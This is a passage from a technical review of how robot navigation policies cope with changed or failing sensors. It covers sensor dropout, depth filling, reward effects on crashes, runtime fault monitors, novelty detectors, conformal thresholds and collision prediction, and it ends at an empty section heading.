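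Rehberg and Alexis also replaced one of the real drone's stereo cameras with a time-of-flight camera in the same position, which reduced that camera's field of view from 87 by 58 degrees to 56 by 44. The drone kept a second stereo camera and flew through the obstacles without retraining. This swap closely resembles those engineers make in practice, but the evidence is one demonstration with no stated number of trials. A single run without a collision rules out only collision rates above 95%. Rehberg and Alexis did not test a lidar, so the warehouse robot's change from lidar to camera is larger than any they tried.

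The conversion depends on accurate values for K, R and t. When Rehberg and Alexis deliberately entered wrong values, performance held up with errors of up to 10% of the training range for the lens and the camera's position, 7.5% for roll and pitch, and 2.5% for yaw. If these percentages refer to the full width of each range, the tolerated errors are 4 cm horizontally, 13.5 degrees in roll, 6.75 degrees in pitch and 9 degrees in yaw. Small differences between cameras of the same model are therefore unlikely to affect this drone. But a yaw error of 9 degrees shifts the apparent position of an obstacle 1 m away by about 16 cm, which is too much for a pallet robot passing through a tight gap.

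### Dropping sensors at random

A policy that always trains with every sensor may learn to depend on one of them. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (Liu, Siravuru and colleagues, 2017) addressed this with Sensor Dropout, which removes whole sensors at random during training. Earlier work had done something similar on fixed datasets, with separate pretraining for each input. Liu and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, where the policy's actions determine what data it gets.

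Their simulated racing car had three inputs: its own position and motion, laser scans, and colour images. Three inputs can be on or off in 2³ = 8 ways. The method excludes the case where all are off and picks one of the other seven with equal probability, so each input is on 4/7 of the time. Removing an input also weakens the total signal that reaches the next layer, so the method multiplies the remaining features by

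α = Σ K_i / Σ δ_i K_i

where K_i is the number of features from input i, and δ_i is 1 if that input is on and 0 if it is off. If the inputs supply 10, 40 and 50 features and the third is off, α is 100/50 = 2.

The policy could still give very different commands for different sets of inputs, which would make the car jerk whenever a sensor failed. To prevent this, an additional loss pulls all the commands towards the one the learning algorithm currently rates best.

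With noise added to the sensors, the score of the policy trained with Sensor Dropout fell by 9.8%, compared with 51.7% for a system that used a separate policy for each sensor and a controller to choose between them. Because the two systems were designed differently, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping sensors during training. With all sensors working, the policy trained with Sensor Dropout had a slightly lower final score than the same kind of policy trained without it. The track had no obstacles or other cars, so the results can't show whether the method prevents collisions.

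Random dropping can also greatly reduce a robot's performance when all its sensors work. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, tested it on a two-armed robot that folded towels, closed zippers and did four other tasks. With every input working, the robot succeeded in 4 of 30 trials after random dropping, compared with 14 of 30 after ordinary training. Their method instead drops whichever input the network currently relies on most, and adds a term that encourages the network to spread its attention evenly. With this method, the robot succeeded in 15 of 30 trials when every input worked. It also succeeded in 15 of 30 when all the camera images had a 10% chance of vanishing each time the robot planned its next movements, while the ordinary policy fell to 2 of 30. Random dropping lacked the extra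 term, so the choice of input may not explain the whole difference, and results on arms may not carry over to navigation. Still, an engineer who uses random dropping should first check that the robot works properly with all its sensors.

Kotian, Subramanyan and Sundaram (2026), in *MAMMOTH*, applied random dropping to a real off-road robot. Its policy takes colour images, thermal images, 3D lidar points and the robot's own speed, and learned from more than nine hours of recorded driving. During training, the software masked colour, lidar and speed each with probability 0.5, and thermal images with probability 0.2 because one of the two datasets had none. The network ignores a masked input and does not try to reconstruct it.

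Kotian and colleagues then switched off sensors on the robot and counted collisions per minute:

| Missing input | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Colour images | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Thermal images | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Lidar | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Speed | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Everything except colour images | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Each test with a missing input lasted 12 minutes, so 1.2 collisions per minute means about 14 collisions. Differences of a few tenths can easily be due to chance, which probably explains why the robot seemed to do better at night without its thermal camera. The increase with colour images alone is more convincing because the rate was roughly twice normal both by day and by night. Adding the lidar back to the colour camera brought the rate down to 0.7 in both conditions.

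The robot can therefore keep driving with one sensor missing. But Kotian and colleagues don't report results for a version trained without masking, so it is unclear how much the masking contributed. The baseline of 0.7 collisions per minute is also poor. At the robot's average speed of 0.8 m/s, that is one collision about every 70 m. The robot was driving through dense vegetation without clear trails, but this collision rate would be unacceptable in a warehouse.

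### Using another image where depth is missing

A depth camera often fails on surfaces that an ordinary image still shows clearly. In *Cross-Modal Reinforcement Learning for Navigation with Degraded Depth Measurements*, Sawant, Zanatta and colleagues (2026) trained a network to use the image where depth readings fail. One branch processes the depth image, another processes a greyscale image, and together they produce a single list of 64 numbers. A decoder has to rebuild the full depth image from this list. In half of the training examples, square patches covered between 20% and 50% of the depth image. To rebuild the missing parts, the network had to learn how the greyscale image relates to depth.

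A drone policy then trained on the 64 numbers, with corrupted depth in some of its simulated rooms. Sawant and colleagues compared it with a policy that used depth only and had never trained on corrupted depth:

| Depth input | Obstacles | Success, depth only | Success, shared | Crashes, depth only | Crashes, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 99.95% | 91.05% | 0.05% | 8.53% |
| Clean | 10 | 91.02% | 78.10% | 5.25% | 19.58% |
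| Clean | 20 | 74.84% | 66.93% | 15.65% | 30.19% |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0.28% | 86.02% | 27.48% | 9.34% |
| Corrupted | 10 | 0.04% | 68.10% | 41.69% | 29.97% |
| Corrupted | 20 | 0.00% | 32.79% | 52.66% | 60.62% |

With corrupted depth, the robot often reached the goal when it used the shared representation and almost never did without it. With clean depth, the shared representation led to far more crashes, even in an empty room. Sawant and colleagues attribute its weaker performance with clean depth to its 64 numbers having to describe two images instead of one. A robot whose depth camera usually works could therefore crash more often overall with this method.

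The comparison doesn't show how much the greyscale image helped, because only the shared policy had trained on corrupted depth. Testing a depth-only policy with the same training would have shown this. Sawant and colleagues also flew the shared policy on a real drone with the depth camera's infrared projector switched off. On average, 25% to 30% of the depth pixels were degraded, with a peak of 61%. The drone reached its goal in all seven corridor layouts, which is encouraging but still compatible with a failure rate as high as 35%.

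Changing the training task can also make a representation more tolerant, without a second sensor. *DeRep* trained a network on about 1.15 million simulated depth images to rebuild each image and to predict which nearby parts of the floor a robot could reach and how long the path to each would be. Drone policies using this network reached the goal without a collision in 84.0% of runs with clean depth images and 50.1% with the strongest corruption. With the same type of network trained only to rebuild images, the success rates were 67.3% and 35.0%, and with one trained from scratch along with the policy, they were 33.5% and 2.9%. Training only to predict reachable floor gave 59.4% under the strongest corruption, but results varied too much between training runs to call this better than combining the two tasks.

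Pushparaju and colleagues left the good depth readings alone and filled only the gaps. Their robot had a 2D lidar and a time-of-flight camera that also took colour images. A network estimated relative depth d̂ from the colour image, and the software used the surviving time-of-flight readings to find the scale:

s = median( d_tof / d̂ )

The median covers only pixels where the camera's confidence is at least 0.5. The software keeps a time-of-flight reading if it meets that threshold and lies between 0.05 and 5 m. For all other pixels, it uses s × d̂. It then adds the resulting points to the lidar's obstacle map.

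If the estimator reports 1.0 for a wall that the time-of-flight camera measures at 2 m, and the same ratio holds across most valid pixels, the scale factor s is 2. A glass door with an estimate of 0.8 then goes on the map at 1.6 m. Multiplying by s corrects a scale error that is uniform across the image, but not the uneven error that Sharma and colleagues found. Pushparaju and colleagues consider the scale unreliable when fewer than about 5% of pixels are valid.

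On recorded drives, adding estimated depth to the lidar increased the number of occupied map cells by 55% in a reflective corridor and by 110% in a lobby with pedestrians. In the lobby, much of the increase came from people's upper bodies, which the lidar could not detect. But when Pushparaju and colleagues examined the corridor cells that were occupied on the new map and free on the lidar-only map, they classified 49.3% as false obstacles produced by the estimator. Another 34.6% lay in areas where the depth camera had no valid reading.

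Filling gaps suits a robot with a hand-written planner, because the planner can use the improved map without retraining. But the real-world results come entirely from replayed recordings, so they can't show how often false obstacles would stop the robot or overestimated distances would make it collide.

### Retraining for one new sensor

Retraining is the most direct option if the warehouse will use the same camera for years. The single-layout policies of Rehberg and Alexis crashed less than their general one, so there is little reason to train for flexibility the robot won't use. If the old policy still works in simulation, it can serve as a teacher for the new one, as in the system of Finke and colleagues. The result depends on how closely the simulated camera resembles the real one. Even after retraining for the real camera's field of view, the end-to-end policy of Gervet and colleagues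 failed in most of its real runs.

Retraining can also make a model worse at what it did well before. One small depth estimator from Pushparaju and colleagues had a typical error of 0.51 m on a standard set of indoor images and 2.16 m in the lobby. Further training on corridor images cut the lobby error to 0.38 m but raised the error on the standard set to 1.55 m. A similar estimator trained on both kinds of image had an error of 0.59 m on the standard set but 2.27 m in the lobby. An engineer who retrains a navigation policy on one building should repeat the tests from every other building where the robot works.

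### Tolerance and risk

A policy that stops when its readings make no sense protects the robot and the people around it, even though the stops are a nuisance. Training for tolerance can remove this protection. With corrupted depth and 20 obstacles, the depth-only policy in the study by Sawant and colleagues timed out in 47% of runs, while the shared policy timed out in 7% but crashed more often.

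Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, examined this effect with a simulated robot in a 10 m by 10 m maze. The robot received 20 lidar distances and the direction and distance of its goal. Inside a square zone, the simulator added strong random errors, on a scale of metres, to every lidar distance. One policy trained without such zones and another trained with zones 3 m wide. Each then made 100 runs without noise and 100 with zones 7 m wide:

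| Training | Test | Reached goal | Crashed | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | no noise | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| No noise | noise | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| Noise | no noise | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| Noise | noise | 49 | 51 | 0 |

Training with noise nearly doubled the number of successful runs in the noisy maze, but it also more than doubled the crashes. The policy trained without noise often stopped inside the zone. The noise-trained policy never timed out, but it crashed in more than half its runs. It also crashed more often than the policy trained without noise when the lidar worked perfectly.

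Wisniewski and colleagues attribute this to the reward, and the arithmetic supports them. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, a crash cost 1 point, and each step cost 1/50 of a point, with a limit of 50 steps. Standing still for a whole run therefore cost 1 point, the same as the crash penalty. Suppose the robot drives for k steps and then reaches the goal with probability p or crashes. Its expected score is

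p − (1 − p) − k/50

which is better than −1 whenever p is greater than k/100. For a 20-step run, driving blind pays off if it succeeds more than 20% of the time. If a crash cost 10 points instead of 1, the threshold would rise to about 85%. An engineer should do this calculation before adding noise or missing sensors to training. Too large a penalty can produce a robot that hardly moves, so the right value also needs testing.

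The policy trained without noise happened to stop when it received noisy readings. It had not learned to stop as a precaution, because its training included no such readings, and another policy could respond to them by speeding up.

Training with noise did not help every learning algorithm either. The figures above are for proximal policy optimization. A second algorithm, TD3, did best in every test when it trained without noise. Over 500 runs per test, it reached the goal in 87.2% of runs in tests without noise and 51.4% in tests with the largest noise zones. The noise-trained policy in the table averaged 68.0% and 54.0%, so TD3 trained without noise was far better with a working lidar and almost as good with a faulty one.

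A policy can tolerate a different sensor without colliding more often. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Resilient Legged Local Navigation*, trained a policy for the four-legged ANYmal with half of the obstacles and pits missing from its map. The policy also received joint torques, accelerations and other measurements from the robot's body, so it could detect contact with something that wasn't on the map. During training, a second network, which estimated future rewards, received the true map and contact forces. An extra loss made the policy's internal features more like that network's, which helped the policy infer what its map lacked.

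Jin and colleagues compared it with the same policy trained on complete maps and with a hand-written planner, in simulation:

| Obstacles on the map | Success, incomplete maps in training | Success, complete maps in training | Success, planner | Collision count, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.7% | 93.3% | 100% | 0 / 1.4 / 0.2 |
| Half | 92.0% | 54.0% | 61% | 1.9 / 32.1 / 23.8 |
| None | 84.0% | 33.3% | 53% | 4.6 / 48.3 / 24.9 |

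The collision count rises for every tenth of a second of contact, so a robot that keeps pushing against an obstacle scores badly. After touching an obstacle that wasn't on its map, the robot trained on incomplete maps backed away and stepped around it. The planner got stuck against such obstacles both in simulation and on the real robot.

Two differences probably explain why this policy had fewer collisions while the noise-trained lidar policy had more. The legged robot could detect obstacles missing from its map by contact, whereas the wheeled robot had only its lidar to detect a wall inside the noise zone. Contact with the legged robot's body or thighs also reduced its reward without ending the run, so it could learn what to do after contact.

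Jin and colleagues found that the policy still can't handle kinds of map error that were absent from training, and false obstacles on the map can block the robot's path. The robot also has to touch an obstacle that is missing from the map before the policy can react, which is unacceptable around people.

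## Detecting at run time that the sensor input has changed

A warehouse robot's sensor input can change without its engineer knowing, for example when a technician fits a spare camera of another model, a pallet knocks a sensor's bracket, or an update alters the readings. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca et al., 2026) uses recordings from a car whose radar measured distance in steps of 0.0596 m before a firmware upgrade and 0.0438 m afterwards. Software that kept the old step size would place an object 4.38 m away at 5.96 m without reporting an error.

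A runtime monitor is a program that checks for changes in the sensor input while the robot works and raises an alarm when it finds one. The simplest monitors are a few lines of code and need no training.

### Cheap checks

The simplest check counts missing readings. Suppose the old lidar normally returned no distance for 5% of its beams. With the new camera, 270 of the 360 directions (75%) have no measurement, so an alarm set at 20% goes off on the first frame. The check must count missing readings before any software fills the gaps. Once the converter has written 10 m into those 270 entries, the share of missing readings is zero, which makes the camera appear more reliable than the lidar.

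Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving vehicles, has a module that detects when a lidar is blocked. The module, described in *blockage diag*, takes the raw lidar points, marks regions with no returns, and reports what share of the view is blocked. Autoware's *point cloud* lists blockage diagnostics among the modules that the default setup leaves out, so an engineer should confirm that the check is running. TIER IV's *Evaluate LiDAR diagnostics* describes a suitable test, in which the engineer covers the lidar with something the laser can't penetrate, such as a box, and confirms that errors appear, then confirms that an uncovered lidar produces none.

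The alarm's threshold determines which faults it detects. In Chandra and colleagues' recordings, an alarm triggered below 80% of the normal count would have detected the film over the lidar's window but missed the dust.

A histogram of distances can reveal errors even when every reading is valid. The monitor sorts the last minute's distances into bins and compares the share in each bin, p_i, with the share in the training data, q_i:

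H = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

H is 0 if the histograms of training and current distances are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If 10% of the training distances were at maximum range and at least 75% of the current ones are, H is at least 0.65. A forgotten conversion from millimetres also raises H, because it puts nearly every entry at the 10 m limit. However, H also rises without any fault when the robot leaves a narrow aisle for the loading dock, and it stays the same if the beams arrive in reverse order. *Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2024) uses both the positions and the strength of the returns to score noise from weather or faulty hardware.

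Timing checks look for late or missing frames. ROS Index's *diagnostic topic monitor* measures how often messages arrive and how old each message is, using the time stamp in its header. Both checks can miss a frozen sensor. In *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026), the test software replaced 30% of lidar scans with the last valid scan. A frequency monitor would not have detected this fault, and the age monitor would also have missed it if the repeated scans carried new time stamps. Comparing each scan with the previous one is a better test for a frozen sensor, because noise means that two real scans are almost never identical.

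Delayed sensor data can be as dangerous as missing data. Possenti and colleagues' fault-injection toolkit delays camera and lidar frames by up to 0.8 s. At 1.2 m/s, the warehouse robot travels 0.96 m in that time, about the distance it needs to stop.

The most informative cheap check compares the scan with the robot's own motion. A robot driving at speed v towards a stationary wall should measure

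r(t + Δt) = r(t) − vΔt

Comparing depth readings with the robot's motion can reveal when the box is within 0.45 m, too close for the camera to measure. At 0.5 m/s and ten frames a second, the robot advances 5 cm per frame, so a reading of 0.46 m should be followed by one of 0.41 m. Instead the next reading is 10 m, which is impossible for a stationary object. A person stepping out of the way also makes a near reading jump to the wall behind, so the check will produce some false alarms. The same comparison can detect a wrong scale. If the wheels measure 1.2 m of travel while the measured distance to the wall shrinks by 1.56 m, the readings are 30% too long.

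A learned model can make the prediction instead of this formula. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) uses one to predict the robot's next observations and rewards, and flags a change when either prediction error is more than three standard deviations from its recent average. If someone swaps the sensor while the robot is switched off, this method can miss the change because the average starts from the new sensor's errors.

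An engineer can also check two range sensors against each other, but only on surfaces that both should detect. A camera and a 2D lidar will give different readings for a low box even when both work, so the comparison should use walls and rack uprights.

For the warehouse robot, these checks would probably divide up the errors as follows:

| Error | Invalid share, before filling | Histogram | Timing | Robot's motion |
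|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered directions filled with 10 m | detects | detects | misses | misses |
| Box inside the minimum distance, filled with 10 m | detects | may detect | misses | detects |
| Millimetres read as metres, clipped to 10 m | misses | detects | misses | misses |
| Beams in reverse order | misses | misses | misses | detects |
| Last image repeated | misses | misses | may detect | detects |
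| All distances 30% too long | misses | may detect | misses | detects |

The motion check does not detect a constant reading of 10 m, because open floor extending beyond the sensor's range also gives that reading however the robot moves. The check works only when the robot is moving and something is within range.

### Learned novelty detection

Hand-written checks cover only the errors somebody thought of. A novelty detector is instead fitted to normal data and scores how unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), each new input is.

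One common score is reconstruction error. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. Training uses only normal data, so the network learns to rebuild normal inputs well and usually does worse on others. For an observation o with n entries and a rebuilt version ô, the score is

e = (1/n) Σ (o_i − ô_i)²

In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) made early use of this idea on a robot that steered by camera. When the autoencoder flagged an image as novel, the robot switched from its learned predictions to a cautious hand-designed behaviour. In familiar kinds of places, it drove 50% faster than a robot that was always cautious. Richter and Roy argue that such a robot can work in any environment, including those its training didn't cover, but this requires the detector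 to flag every input on which the network is dangerously wrong.

An autoencoder can also combine the checks that need little computation. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) trained one on twelve numbers that summarise each lidar scan from a ground robot: the count of points, five measures of how the points fill the space, the age of the scan, the gap between the positions estimated from lidar and from radar, two measures of motion, and two of the strength of the returns. The training data came from one drive through a tunnel in clear air. The autoencoder caused no unnecessary switch to radar on a drive in clear air along a different route.

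In dense smoke, the robot switched to radar after 78 s, 52 s before its lidar scans became too old to use. When Mukherjee and colleagues removed the point count and the five spatial measures and retrained the network, the switch came at 125 s. Removing the gap between lidar and radar delayed the switch by only 0.3 s. On that drive, the early switch depended mostly on simple counts of points and occupied space. But an earlier switch isn't necessarily better, since no independent measurement showed when the lidar became unreliable. The autoencoder also runs only when a new scan arrives, so it can't detect that scans have stopped. A separate rule raises an alarm when the latest scan is more than 1.5 s old.

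A different kind of score uses the policy's own network. Each layer turns the observation into a list of numbers, called features. The engineer passes the training data through the network and records the mean μ of the features at one layer, along with their covariance Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. For a new observation with features z, the Mahalanobis distance is

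D = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

The Mahalanobis distance D measures how far the feature vector z lies from the training average, in units of the normal variation in that direction. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but D is 2.1 for the first and 8.9 for the second, because one feature was hardly ever high while the other was low in training.

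### Wrong readings that look ordinary

Both scores depend only on the observation. When the fill rule records a box 0.4 m away as 10 m of free floor, the camera's part of the scan can be the same as at the end of an aisle that opens onto an empty hall. Identical inputs get identical scores, so no detector that takes only the current scan can tell the two cases apart. If every distance is 30% too long, a 2 m aisle looks like a 2.6 m aisle, and the incorrect scan resembles the training data if the training warehouse had aisles of that width.

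Reconstruction error can also be low for an unfamiliar input that is easy to reconstruct. *Fare* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) found that detectors based on reconstruction error struggled with blocked paths that had few visual features.

A detector can also raise an alarm at a change that doesn't matter. In the same comparison, one reconstruction method raised false alarms over fine detail in the image, and Wang and colleagues' own detector sometimes reacted too early to chairs and tables. A new camera can trigger such alarms just because it is noisier. If a feature normally varies by 1 cm, an error of 5 cm gives a Mahalanobis distance of 5, even though a robot that keeps half a metre of clearance doesn't need to change course.

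Possenti and colleagues warn that combined faults may go undetected by a threshold-based detector because they resemble normal variation between scenes. For example, an unbalanced lidar scanner in fog might produce blind spots that keep moving. The researchers inferred these combinations from single faults, so it is unknown how often the combinations occur in practice.

A monitor needs information from outside the scan, such as wheel measurements or a second sensor, to detect a wrong scan that looks ordinary. The warehouse robot can also compare its scan with a stored one from the same spot each time it returns to its charger, where the true distances are fixed. A plain hardware swap is even easier to detect, by comparing the sensor's model and serial number with a stored record at start-up. Monitors can also watch the policy's actions and its progress towards the goal, as Agia does for robot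 arms.

### Measuring a detector and setting its threshold

A detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold detects more faults but also raises the false-alarm rate, the share of normal frames that set off the alarm. Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of faults detected against the false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. As Pham and colleagues note, a score with an AUROC below 0.5 can still be informative, because it tends to be lower for faulty frames than for normal ones. Reversing the score turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7.

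A monitor with a high AUROC can still be useless at a low false-alarm rate. If 5% of normal frames score higher than every faulty frame and the other 95% score lower than every faulty frame, the AUROC is 0.95, but the monitor detects no faults at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold for a given false-alarm rate α. The engineer collects n scores from normal data that the detector was not trained on, sorts them, and takes as the threshold the k-th smallest, where

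k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With 999 scores and α = 1%, k is 990. A new normal score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. Only the top ten ranks are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10/1,000 = 1%. With fewer than 99 scores at the same α, k is larger than n and no finite threshold gives the guarantee.

This argument works for any detector and any distribution of scores, but it assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. Consecutive frames from one robot are not exchangeable, because a thousand frames from one aisle are nearly the same frame repeated. Using the highest score from each of many separate runs comes closer to meeting the assumption, and the 1% then applies to a run instead of a frame. The argument also requires held-out data. Mukherjee and colleagues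 set their threshold at the 99th percentile of errors on the data used to train the network, so new normal data may well exceed it more than 1% of the time.

Swapping the lidar for a camera breaks exchangeability, because the calibration scores come from the lidar and the new scores come from the camera. The alarm could then sound on every frame or on none. The engineer can restore the guarantee by recalibrating with the camera, but the new threshold will then allow for any errors the camera makes routinely, such as missing boxes within 0.45 m. The engineer should therefore recalibrate only after the camera has passed the tests in the earlier stages.

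Even when its assumption holds, the guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but does not limit missed failures. A monitor that ignores the sensor and uses a random number as its score satisfies the guarantee but detects only 1% of faulty frames.

### InFeR and abrupt failures

Wang and colleagues built a detector into the policy itself. They first called the system Fare and later renamed it InFeR. It modifies a policy trained by imitation on 30 hours of human-controlled driving, and it needs no examples of failure.

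InFeR works in four steps.

1. A layer between the image encoder and the part that chooses the command describes each image by a set of normal distributions, with means m_j and variances s_j². Training pulls them all towards mean 0 and variance 1, except where the policy needs the information to choose its command.
2. The score is the remaining gap, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

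   KL = ½ Σ ( m_j² + s_j² − 1 − ln s_j² )

A distribution with mean 3 and variance 1 adds 4.5 to the score, while one with mean 0.5 and variance 1 adds 0.125. Unfamiliar images tend to score higher. A form of conformal prediction sets a threshold that varies over time. At each step, the threshold is the average score at that step of the calibration runs plus a fixed margin, which is based on each run's largest deviation from the average. Grad-CAM traces the score back to the parts of the image that raised it. InFeR divides the image into left, middle and right, and moves the robot away from the unfamiliar part. If the alarm persists after several attempts, it calls for help.

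InFeR therefore sorts failures by where they appear in the image and whether the alarm goes away. It does not identify their cause, so a blacked-out camera and a dead end both lead to a call for help.

For step 3, Wang and colleagues cut their calibration drives into segments that don't overlap, and argue that this makes the scores exchangeable. The scores are still not fully exchangeable, because two segments from one drive share a corridor and its lighting.

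Wang and colleagues compared detectors on 180 recorded runs of 10 s each, half of them with a failure at the 8 s mark. InFeR did best overall. The most useful result for an engineer is that, with identical autoencoder weights, the KL score detected failures better than reconstruction error did. They suggest that the compressed features carry less noise than a rebuilt image.

They then ran 20 trials of each failure type on a real four-legged robot with three cameras, using two policies called GNM and DECISION. "Handled" means that the robot detected the failure and then either recovered or correctly asked for help:

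| Failure | GNM detected | GNM handled | DECISION detected | DECISION handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacked-out images | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Dead end | – | – | 20 | 19 |
| Obstruction with a way around | – | – | 20 | 15 |
| Moving obstacle close by | 18 | 14 | 18 | 17 |
| Goal out of reach | 20 | 19 | – | – |

Twenty detections in 20 independent trials would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%. The sensor-failure trials are less varied than independent trials would be, because black images are much alike. The result shows that InFeR reliably detects black images. The robot called for help 5 s after the first alarm with DECISION and 10 s after it with GNM. InFeR calls for help only after its recovery attempts fail, so a robot with no working camera may keep turning or reversing during that time.

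A black image is about the easiest sensor failure to detect. It resembles nothing in the training data and appears suddenly in the middle of a run, so the score jumps. When a converter makes a camera's output look like a lidar scan, the readings are plausible and are wrong from the first frame, so the score does not jump. InFeR's tests included no sensor of this kind, so its perfect result on sensor failure is not evidence that it would detect one.

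### 360 alarms an hour

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but the warehouse robot checks ten frames a second:

10 × 3,600 × 0.01 = 360 false alarms an hour

At 10 frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 frames produces one false alarm every ten seconds on average, and someone will soon switch the monitor off. Limiting false alarms to one per eight-hour shift would require a rate of 1 in 288,000 frames. Setting the threshold with the conformal rule would then take at least 287,999 calibration scores, or about eight hours of driving, even if consecutive frames were exchangeable.

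Averaging the score over a window of frames reduces false alarms. Suppose normal scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and follow a normal distribution. If the frames are independent, an average over W frames has a standard deviation of 1/√W, so with 25 frames it falls to 0.2. A threshold of 0.8 then lies four standard deviations above normal. Now suppose a weak fault raises every score by 1, and a strong one raises every score by 10:

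| | Each frame alone | Average of 25 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2.33 | 0.8 |
| Normal frames above the threshold, per hour | 360 | about 1 |
| Chance that a given frame reveals the weak fault | 9% | 84%, once the window is full |
| Typical delay, weak fault | 1.1 s | 2 s |
| Typical delay, strong fault | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |

Averaging removes nearly all the false alarms. It barely delays the alarm for a strong fault but adds about a second for a weak one. At 1.2 m/s, the robot travels 2.4 m during the 2 s delay, two and a half times its stopping distance.

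Real frames are correlated, which can undo the benefit of averaging. With an average correlation of 0.2 between frames in the window, 25 frames are equivalent to only 25 / (1 + 24 × 0.2) ≈ 4.3 independent ones. The average score then exceeds 0.8 in nearly 5% of normal frames, or about 1,700 an hour, which is worse than not averaging. The engineer should therefore set the threshold from averaged scores on recorded drives rather than from the formula for independent frames.

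Mukherjee and colleagues averaged their last 50 scores, which covered 10 s at their lidar's rate of about five scans a second. That is reasonable for choosing which sensor to use for estimating position as smoke gradually thickens, but the warehouse robot would travel 12 m in that time. It could run two alarms on the same score: a fast one with a high threshold for blackouts and frozen images, and a slow one with a low threshold for dirt and drift.

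## Detecting at run time that the policy is failing

An input monitor can raise an alarm at a change that doesn't affect the robot's performance. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) gave two simulated robots boxes of unfamiliar sizes to close, and the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that compared the camera images with those from earlier successful runs raised an alarm in every one of these successful runs.

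Some harmful changes don't appear in the sensor readings. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) flew a drone between obstacles while a fan blew at it. A depth image doesn't show wind, but the drone came closer to the obstacles as the wind got stronger.

The alternative is to monitor the policy itself, through its outputs, the results of its actions, or the activity inside its network.

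### Policy scores and collisions

Many policies score each possible action and take the highest-scoring one. Nearly equal scores might be a warning that the policy is failing. Pham and colleagues tested this idea in VLN-SAFE, their benchmark of six published agents that follow written instructions through simulated homes. Each agent made 1,839 runs on the main set of routes.

The simulator's usual setting for contact is sliding, in which an agent that moves into a wall glides along it. The other setting, blocking, keeps the agent where it is, which is closer to what happens to a real robot.

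| Agent | Success, sliding | Success, blocking | Successful runs with contact, sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 50.5% | 41.7% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 41.5% | 40.2% |
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 31.4% | 56.8% |
| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 27.7% | 38.5% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 12.1% | 40.9% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 10.4% | 41.5% |

When the simulator let agents slide along obstacles, OmniNav had the highest success rate and also the largest number of successful runs that included contact. Its success rate fell by more than half when the simulator prevented sliding. Some programs infer a collision only when the agent fails to move. With sliding allowed, that test missed the contact in 78% to 88% of the runs that had any, so it could also miss a robot scraping along a rack.

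Pham and colleagues then tested which signals predict a collision within the next three moves, with blocking on. They took three signals from the policy: how evenly it spread its scores, the gap between its two best options, and the probability it gave to stopping. A fourth signal was the clearance ahead, calculated from depth images. The fifth was movement history, which records whether the agent is back at a position and heading from which an earlier forward step failed. The table gives each signal's AUROC (0.5 is guessing):

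| Agent | Policy scores, lowest to highest | Depth clearance | Movement history |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 0.416–0.673 | 0.811 | 0.891 |
| ETPNav | 0.492–0.564 | 0.759 | 0.916 |
| OmniNav | 0.493 (one score only) | 0.826 | 0.862 |
| StreamVLN | 0.358–0.539 | 0.832 | 0.981 |
| CMA | 0.301–0.523 | 0.826 | 0.974 |
| Seq2Seq | 0.412–0.415 | 0.779 | 0.931 |

The policy scores were poor predictors. This is not very surprising, since they rank actions by how well they follow the instruction, and an agent can give an action a high score even when a table is in the way. The lowest result was 0.301, for CMA's probability of stopping. Reversing that score raises the result to 0.699, which is still below the worst depth result. An engineer would also have to find out for each agent whether a high score means danger or safety.

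Movement history appears to be the best signal, but it can't predict an agent's first collision because its list of failed steps is empty until the agent has been blocked once. After that, prediction is easy because the same step from the same place nearly always fails again. Across all agents, only one of the steps this signal flagged did not end in a collision.

The high AUROC also reflects how often the agents repeated their mistakes. CMA averaged 299.8 blocked steps per run in 3.63 episodes of contact, or about 83 pushes against the same obstacle per episode. Movement history can predict all of these except the first, which is the one that matters if the obstacle is a person. When Pham and colleagues counted only decisions at places with no earlier blocked step, depth clearance still had an AUROC of 0.714 to 0.851, compared with 0.478 to 0.645 for the policy scores.

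### A guard that vetoes forward steps

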